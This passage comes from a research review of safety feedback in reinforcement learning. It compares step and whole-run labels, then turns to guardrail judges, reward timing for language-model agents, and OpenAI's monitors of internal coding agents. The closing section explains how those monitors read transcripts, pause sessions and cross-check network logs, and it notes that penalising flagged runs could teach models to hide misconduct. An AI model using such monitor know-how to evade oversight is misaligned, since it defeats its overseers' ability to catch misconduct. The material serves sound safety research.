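If the estimate is below one half, the step gets a cost of 1. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so it always gets this cost. A safe step can get it by mistake if it occurs mostly in unsafe segments. These errors overstate the danger, so a policy that keeps the learned costs within the limit also keeps the true costs within it, provided the data cover every state and the classifier fits them perfectly.

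This caution can lead the classifier to mark harmless steps as unsafe. With the earlier 1% chance of a violation per step, only 37% of 100-step runs are safe, so a harmless step that occurs at the same rate in safe and unsafe runs would score about 0.37 and be marked unsafe. More runs from the same agent would not help, but shorter segments would, since 61% of 50-step segments are safe. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also finds that shorter segments help with yes-or-no feedback, based on a bound that grows exponentially with segment length.

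Chirra and colleagues met this problem in their driving tasks, where an untrained agent was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. They labelled individual steps in those tasks and in four robot tasks where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. In seven of their 11 benchmark tasks, they used one label per episode.

To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only novel runs. The program groups similar states and counts how often each group has appeared in labelled runs. A run is novel if it contains enough states from groups that have never appeared in labelled runs. As the agent settles into familiar behaviour, it produces fewer novel runs, so the evaluator gets fewer queries. In a comparison with about 2,000 queries per method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

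On a circling task with one verdict per episode, RLSF broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two methods that received a verdict on every run. On seven of the 11 benchmarks, it reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run with known costs. A script generated all the feedback, so these results don't include human mistakes.

The team could also reuse the learned costs: they trained a four-legged robot with costs learned from a simpler one, without new labels. On the circling task, the four-legged robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained on the true costs, but it earned less reward.

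All the benefits of RLSF come from coarser, fewer or reusable labels. Its cost function has no memory, so it couldn't learn the five-minute limit on exposure to the gas unless the state already included a counter for exposure time.

### LoBiSaRL: long-term safety from step labels

When step labels are practical to collect, an agent can use them to guarantee safety far ahead, but only under strong assumptions. In *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto give a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall as an example of an irrecoverable state. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, requires every remaining step to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, even during training.

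An earlier paper, *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), also uses step labels, but reduces their number by asking only about regions where the agent is unsure. Labelling whole runs therefore isn't the only way to save effort. But Wachi and colleagues point out that this method requires a known safe action in every state, which the car near the wall doesn't have.

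LoBiSaRL makes four assumptions instead:

- A weighted sum of known features determines how likely a state and action are to be safe. The agent has to learn the weights.
- The function that turns this sum into a probability is smooth and always increases noticeably with the sum.
- Similar states and actions have similar features.
- The agent knows a cautious policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, that limits how much the state can change in one step. Other actions may change it more, in proportion to how far they depart from the cautious one.

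Together, these limit how fast safety can deteriorate. Suppose the safety score can fall by at most 0.02 per step under the cautious policy. With 100 steps left, a score 2 points above the minimum is enough to stay safe to the end. The agent can depart from the cautious policy only if its score is higher than it needs to be.

The agent can therefore anticipate a hazard without experiencing a disaster. But long runs need large margins. A car at 100 km/h also moves almost 3 metres in a tenth of a second whatever the driver does, so the cautious policy may not limit changes very tightly in the states that matter most. Wachi and colleagues report that LoBiSaRL was safer than existing methods without losing much reward. Its foresight comes from a long horizon and the four assumptions, not from memory or labels that take less effort.

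### Learning from stored runs

Offline learners use runs that already exist, so people can label the runs afterwards. In PreSa, a method Gong and colleagues proposed in 2026, a judge looks at pairs of segments and says which one does the task better and whether each is safe. The policy learns to make safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

In the main results, PreSa met the cost limit on 14 of 17 tasks, compared with 7 for imitating only the segments labelled safe and 13 for imitating whole runs whose true cost was within the limit. In a small test with human feedback on two driving tasks, 85% of PreSa's runs were safe, compared with 63% for a method that first fits reward and cost models.

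Labelling segments can change the safety rule, though. Gong and colleagues scaled the limit to the length of the segment, so a limit of 25 violations over 1,000 steps became 2.5 over 100. A run with three violations in one segment and none elsewhere is well within the full limit, but that segment counts as unsafe, so PreSa is stricter than the original rule. PreSa doesn't need step labels, but its policy has no memory and sees only the current state.

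Other methods need only a small set of bad examples. *OSIL* combines a few runs known to have high reward and high cost with a large set of runs without safety labels. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost function from non-preferred runs by multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items and the learner must infer which items are responsible. Both methods save effort because nobody has to supply a cost for each step.

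Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use labels to choose which runs an agent should imitate. They first learn a safety score for single states from comparisons of short clips, then average it over each run. They then use 200 random runs, each labelled by whether it exceeded its cost limit, to set the minimum score for inclusion. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are unsafe. If it can't certify any selection, it reports this and uses a cautious one instead.

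The certificate covers the training data, not the resulting policy. Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates on only four of 15 tasks, but the policies met the cost limit on 12. Imitating all the truly safe runs also met the limit on 12, but it requires a verdict on every run. Using a classifier trained on the 200 verdicts alone met the limit on 11, so the clip comparisons added little to the policies' safety. The benefit again comes from labels that are easy to collect, since neither the score nor the policy uses memory.

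Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting single actions differently in imitation, using either the true step costs or the true discounted sum of later costs. On each of five speed-limit tasks, at least one of these versions exceeded the cost limit. On the cheetah task, the cost reached 235 against a limit of 20. They conclude that reweighting single steps breaks up behaviour that is safe only as a whole.

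An imitator only changes how often it copies the actions already recorded in each state and doesn't search for a better plan, so that result is weak evidence that step costs can't encode distant hazards. In the TraCeS experiments, PPO-Lagrangian received the true step costs for a similar cheetah task and could try new actions, and its average cost was 2.1 against a limit of 25.

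## How does the distinction apply to language-model agents?

A language-model agent writes text that includes reasoning and tool calls, which are requests to run a command, search the web or send a message. After each call, the surrounding program adds the result to the record and the model continues. A designer can therefore define a step in several ways. The agent rereads its record before each action, which gives it the memory that the agent at the valve lacked, at least until the record gets too long.

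### Tokens, turns and whole runs

The smallest unit that can be labeled is the token. A turn is everything the model writes before it receives new input, and in an agent it usually ends with a tool call. If a chatbot answers one question with one reply, the turn is the whole run, so a step label and a trajectory label are the same. In an agent run of 40 searches, a label on one turn covers a single search, while a trajectory label covers all 40. A finding that "step labels work better" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the steps were tokens, turns or complete replies.

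The effect of a discount factor also depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a penalty one turn later keeps 99% of its weight. With γ = 0.99 per token and turns of 500 tokens, the same penalty keeps about 0.7%, so the agent gives very little weight to anything after its current reply.

This problem disappears when γ = 1, the value that Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use to train search agents in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. They reward whole turns, but their value function makes a new estimate after every token.

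### The transcript as state

Suppose someone asks an office agent to buy supplies and spend no more than $500 in total. The agent places six orders of $90 each, which comes to $540. A judge who sees only the sixth order has no reason to object, but one who reads the transcript (the record of the instructions, actions and results so far) can add up the earlier orders and mark the sixth as the violation. That mark is still a step label, even though the harm depends on the history. The agent has the same record, so it can learn to stop after five orders.

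The designer doesn't need to build a counter, because the transcript already contains the numbers. But an agent may fail to use what it has read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model specifically to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

The transcript also leaves out most of the outside world. If a colleague is spending from the same budget, neither the agent nor the judge can tell from the transcript that the limit is close. Labelling the whole session doesn't help unless the labeller also sees the bank statement. The agent could check the balance before each order, much as the agent in the tiger problem listens before opening a door.

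Text can also drop out of the transcript. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so agents often replace older text with a summary during long runs. If the summary includes "ordered paper and toner" but not the prices, the agent has no record of how much it has spent. A judge with the full log can still label the sixth order correctly. But the agent gets the same summary whether it has spent $150 or $450, so training on the label can't make it order in one case and stop in the other.

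With a long planning horizon, the label could still teach the agent to write better summaries, because writing the summary is itself an action and the backup can carry the later penalty to it. An agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to include the prices unless someone rewarded the summary directly.

### What the judge reads

Anyone who tests a safety judge has to choose what unit each verdict covers, how much of the run the judge reads, and which runs to include. Studies often change all three together, which makes it impossible to say how much the choice of unit mattered.

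Step labels often ignore earlier steps, partly because rereading the whole session after every step takes a lot of computation. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most guardrails in production, which are programs that check an agent's actions and can block them, judge one tool call at a time. A typical session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeds 100,000 tokens. If a 100,000-token session has 100 steps of equal length, a judge that rereads everything after each step processes about 5 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for one verdict at the end. *AgentTrust* reduces this computation by storing earlier judgements and processing only the new text where possible.

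*BraveGuard* (2026) labels complete runs because the safety of an action may depend on earlier file access, tool outputs, the state of the environment or later network activity. Other agent benchmarks give similar reasons. These are good reasons to read more of the run, but they don't settle whether to label runs or steps, because a step judge can label the network activity when it happens.

A broader change in testing has the same ambiguity. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes how researchers moved from judging single responses to judging full execution traces. They used to test whether a model's text complied with a harmful request, and now they examine what an agent did with its tools. The behaviour being tested therefore changed along with the unit being judged and the evidence used to judge it.

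*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same guardrail models on three sets of completed runs and two sets of single actions. The models read the whole record of each completed run, but for a single action they read the request, the available tools, the transcript so far and the action the agent was about to take. The table shows average accuracy for four models.

| Model | Completed runs | Single actions |
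|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, built to judge completed runs | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard, built to judge single tool calls | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| StepGuard, trained on both | 83.0% | 84.8% |

The first two rows suggest that skill at judging one unit (a completed run or a single action) doesn't transfer well to the other. However, the choice of test set also had a large effect. Across test sets, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 91.8% on completed runs and from 68.8% to 93.9% on single actions. Both ranges are about 25 points wide, while its averages for the two units differ by less than 2 points.

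AgentDoG's errors also suggest that it was judging the whole transcript rather than just the next action. On one set of actions, its accuracy was 51.2% and its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases found, was 66.6%. Together with the other models' scores on the same set, these figures imply that it flagged more than 90% of the actions. *AgentDoG* (2026) trains its models to detect unsafe behaviour at any point in a run, so they may react to an earlier risk even when asked only about the next action.

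A program generates the training data for StepGuard, a guardrail for agents, as groups of runs that are identical up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue. The guardrail has to learn the difference from the action, because the earlier transcript is the same. Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to check actions before an agent took them, since a verdict on a finished run would come too late to block anything. The average success rate of attacks on two benchmarks fell by 77.3% relative to having no guardrail, while task performance fell by 2.8 points.

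Scores can vary between studies even when the unit and judge are the same. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete runs, reports an F1 score of 76.7% for GPT-5.4. Zheng and colleagues measured 69.8% for the same model on the benchmark of that name. Different prompts or benchmark versions could explain the gap, which is larger than many of the differences researchers use to rank judges.

A comparison of how well models judge whole runs can also go wrong when one model can't take in a complete run. The testers could give that model one turn at a time and count the run as unsafe if it flags any turn. If it then does badly, the cause could be the model itself, seeing only one turn at a time, or the rule for combining verdicts. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe turns will flag about 33% of safe 20-turn runs, assuming its errors are independent.

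*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a similar rule but gives its judge more context, namely the original request, the visible history and information about the task's risks. A run is unsafe if the agent carried out at least one action that violates a safety criterion. The verdict on the run therefore adds no information to the verdicts on its actions. The study compares agents under this rule and doesn't test the unit of evaluation itself.

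Researchers could separate the effect of context from the effect of the unit being judged by giving one judge the same runs several times. The judge would first give a verdict on each action in isolation, then on each action with the transcript up to that point. Any improvement would come from the added context. Researchers could then test the effect of the unit by comparing the combined action verdicts with a single verdict on the same complete transcript.

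### Rewards for turns and rewards for runs

The simplest way to train an agent is to score the finished run. In *EPO* (2025), an agent working on text-based household and science tasks receives its only reward after the last turn, 1 for success or 0 for failure. All the turns share that reward without discounting (γ = 1). The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes this approach as simple and robust but slow to credit early decisions that mattered.

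Wei and colleagues compared rewarding only the final score with two methods that also reward useful intermediate turns. One adds the intermediate rewards to the final score and delivers the total at the end, while the other delivers each reward at the turn that earned it. Both give a run the same total reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of reward timing.

One test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back. A single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, which is the kind of irrecoverable state that matters for safety. The agent had one box, a 6 × 6 grid and three turns of up to three moves each. It earned 10 points for solving the puzzle and smaller rewards for putting the box on its target and for writing in the right format. It received a small penalty for each step on which the puzzle remained unsolved.

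| Reward, using PPO | Puzzles solved after 300 training steps |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 38% |
| Outcome and turn rewards, merged at the end | 51% |
| Outcome and turn rewards, each when earned | 66% |

PPO is a standard algorithm that uses a value function to assign credit. The first improvement involved extra reward information, and the second came from delivering the same rewards at different times. Although the puzzle was small, this is a fairly direct comparison of run-level and turn-level rewards.

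The timing of rewards can matter even though the return is the same, because credit depends on a learned value function. In Wei and colleagues' search experiments, PPO credited each token with the rewards still to come, minus the value function's prediction. If the first two turns earn 0.3 and 0.1, and the final answer earns 1, merging the rewards makes the last turn appear to earn 1.4. Given the transcript, a perfect value function would include the 0.4 already earned in its prediction, so subtracting the prediction would leave the same credit as if the rewards had arrived turn by turn. A value function that is still being trained makes errors that add noise to the credit. In this case, turn-level rewards make credit assignment easier without adding information.

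GRPO, another common algorithm, has no value function. It samples several runs for the same prompt, compares each run's score with the group's average, and gives every token in a run the same credit. It therefore penalizes a good search when the agent later writes a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues developed a version that also compares alternatives at each turn. In a task with one search and one answer, this version answered correctly 50% of the time, compared with 33% for merged rewards. When only the final answer was rewarded, the agent eventually made no successful searches and got every answer wrong.

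The turn-by-turn version quickly becomes too expensive. With eight samples at each turn, a five-turn task requires 8⁴ = 4,096 runs for every question.

The differences were smaller on seven sets of questions that could require several searches. PPO with turn rewards gave the exact answer 44.7% of the time on average, compared with 43.2% for outcome rewards alone and 42.9% for merged rewards. Wei and colleagues took the 42.9% figure from another paper, which also used different turn rewards, so the comparison with merged rewards doesn't isolate the effect of reward timing.

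In these experiments, a language model that knew the correct answer scored each intermediate turn. It gave 0.1 for the right format and 0.3 for finding useful information, then subtracted 0.1 for each search so far. A correctly formatted, useful search therefore earned 0.3 if it came first and 0.1 if it came third. The transcript contains the search history needed to calculate this penalty.

Wei and colleagues also split runs into separate turns and trained on each turn as if it were a complete task, with the earlier transcript as its prompt. With turn rewards, the share of correct answers fell from 44.7% to 29.3%, even though the agent often earned high rewards for its intermediate turns. They attribute this to the agent optimising local rewards at the expense of the final answer. A shorter planning horizon would have this effect, since a search would get no credit for helping the agent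 answer later. (In MONA, the overseer's approval supplies that missing credit.)

However, the horizon is probably not the whole explanation. Splitting the runs also lowered the result for outcome rewards alone, from 43.2% to 33.5%, and Wei and colleagues used different software for the split versions.

*ProCredit* (2026) combines run-level and turn-level rewards but gives them different horizons. The run-level score is not discounted, while the turn-level credit can use a discount factor of γ = 0.95. At that value, an extra turn that changes nothing reduces by 5% the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards. If every run in a group succeeds, the run-level scores are equal and cancel out, so only the turn-level credit distinguishes the runs. The shortest run had the highest average credit in 92–94% of such groups.

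This preference for short runs could discourage safety checks. Suppose an agent can delete a file immediately, which is the right choice 90% of the time, or first spend a turn checking whether anyone needs it. If it earns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.95 per turn, checking earns more turn-level credit only if it raises the success rate above 0.9 / 0.95, or about 94.7%. With γ = 1, any improvement would be enough. The designer could also add a penalty for deleting a file that someone needs.

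### OpenAI's monitors

In 2026, OpenAI changed both the inputs to its monitors and the timing of their verdicts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitor that reviewed an agent's tool use and reasoning after a session ended and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

In July, after limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods, OpenAI wrote that "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices" to track the goal of a run. It proposed asking whether each action is allowed and also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

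Step-level feedback can still take account of the trajectory so far. OpenAI's new monitor reads the trajectory while the agent is working and can pause the session so that the user can decide whether it should continue. The monitor therefore judges steps with access to the history, and because it assesses the likely outcome, it needs a forward-looking label.

OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with its new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the ones they missed were low in severity. It gave no success rates, and the replayed runs didn't always unfold the same way, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

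A further OpenAI post on 29 October, summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, describes a monitor that checks internal coding agents and the company's most advanced training runs at the end of each turn. It also checks whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window. If the monitor finds something suspicious, an investigating program can read transcripts from several context windows, including text that the agent no longer has. For sensitive work, another program compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside records to look for events that the transcripts don't include.

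In a replay of an earlier security incident, the system alerted staff more than 30 hours before the point when the real breach occurred. This shows the practical value of a verdict during the run, when someone can still act on it. As NDTV Profit notes, though, a retrospective test doesn't show that the system would catch every similar incident in time.

If a monitor flags a run during training, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the model to hide its misconduct. OpenAI's experience therefore supports using monitors that read the whole history, but it doesn't show whether step rewards or trajectory rewards train safer agents.
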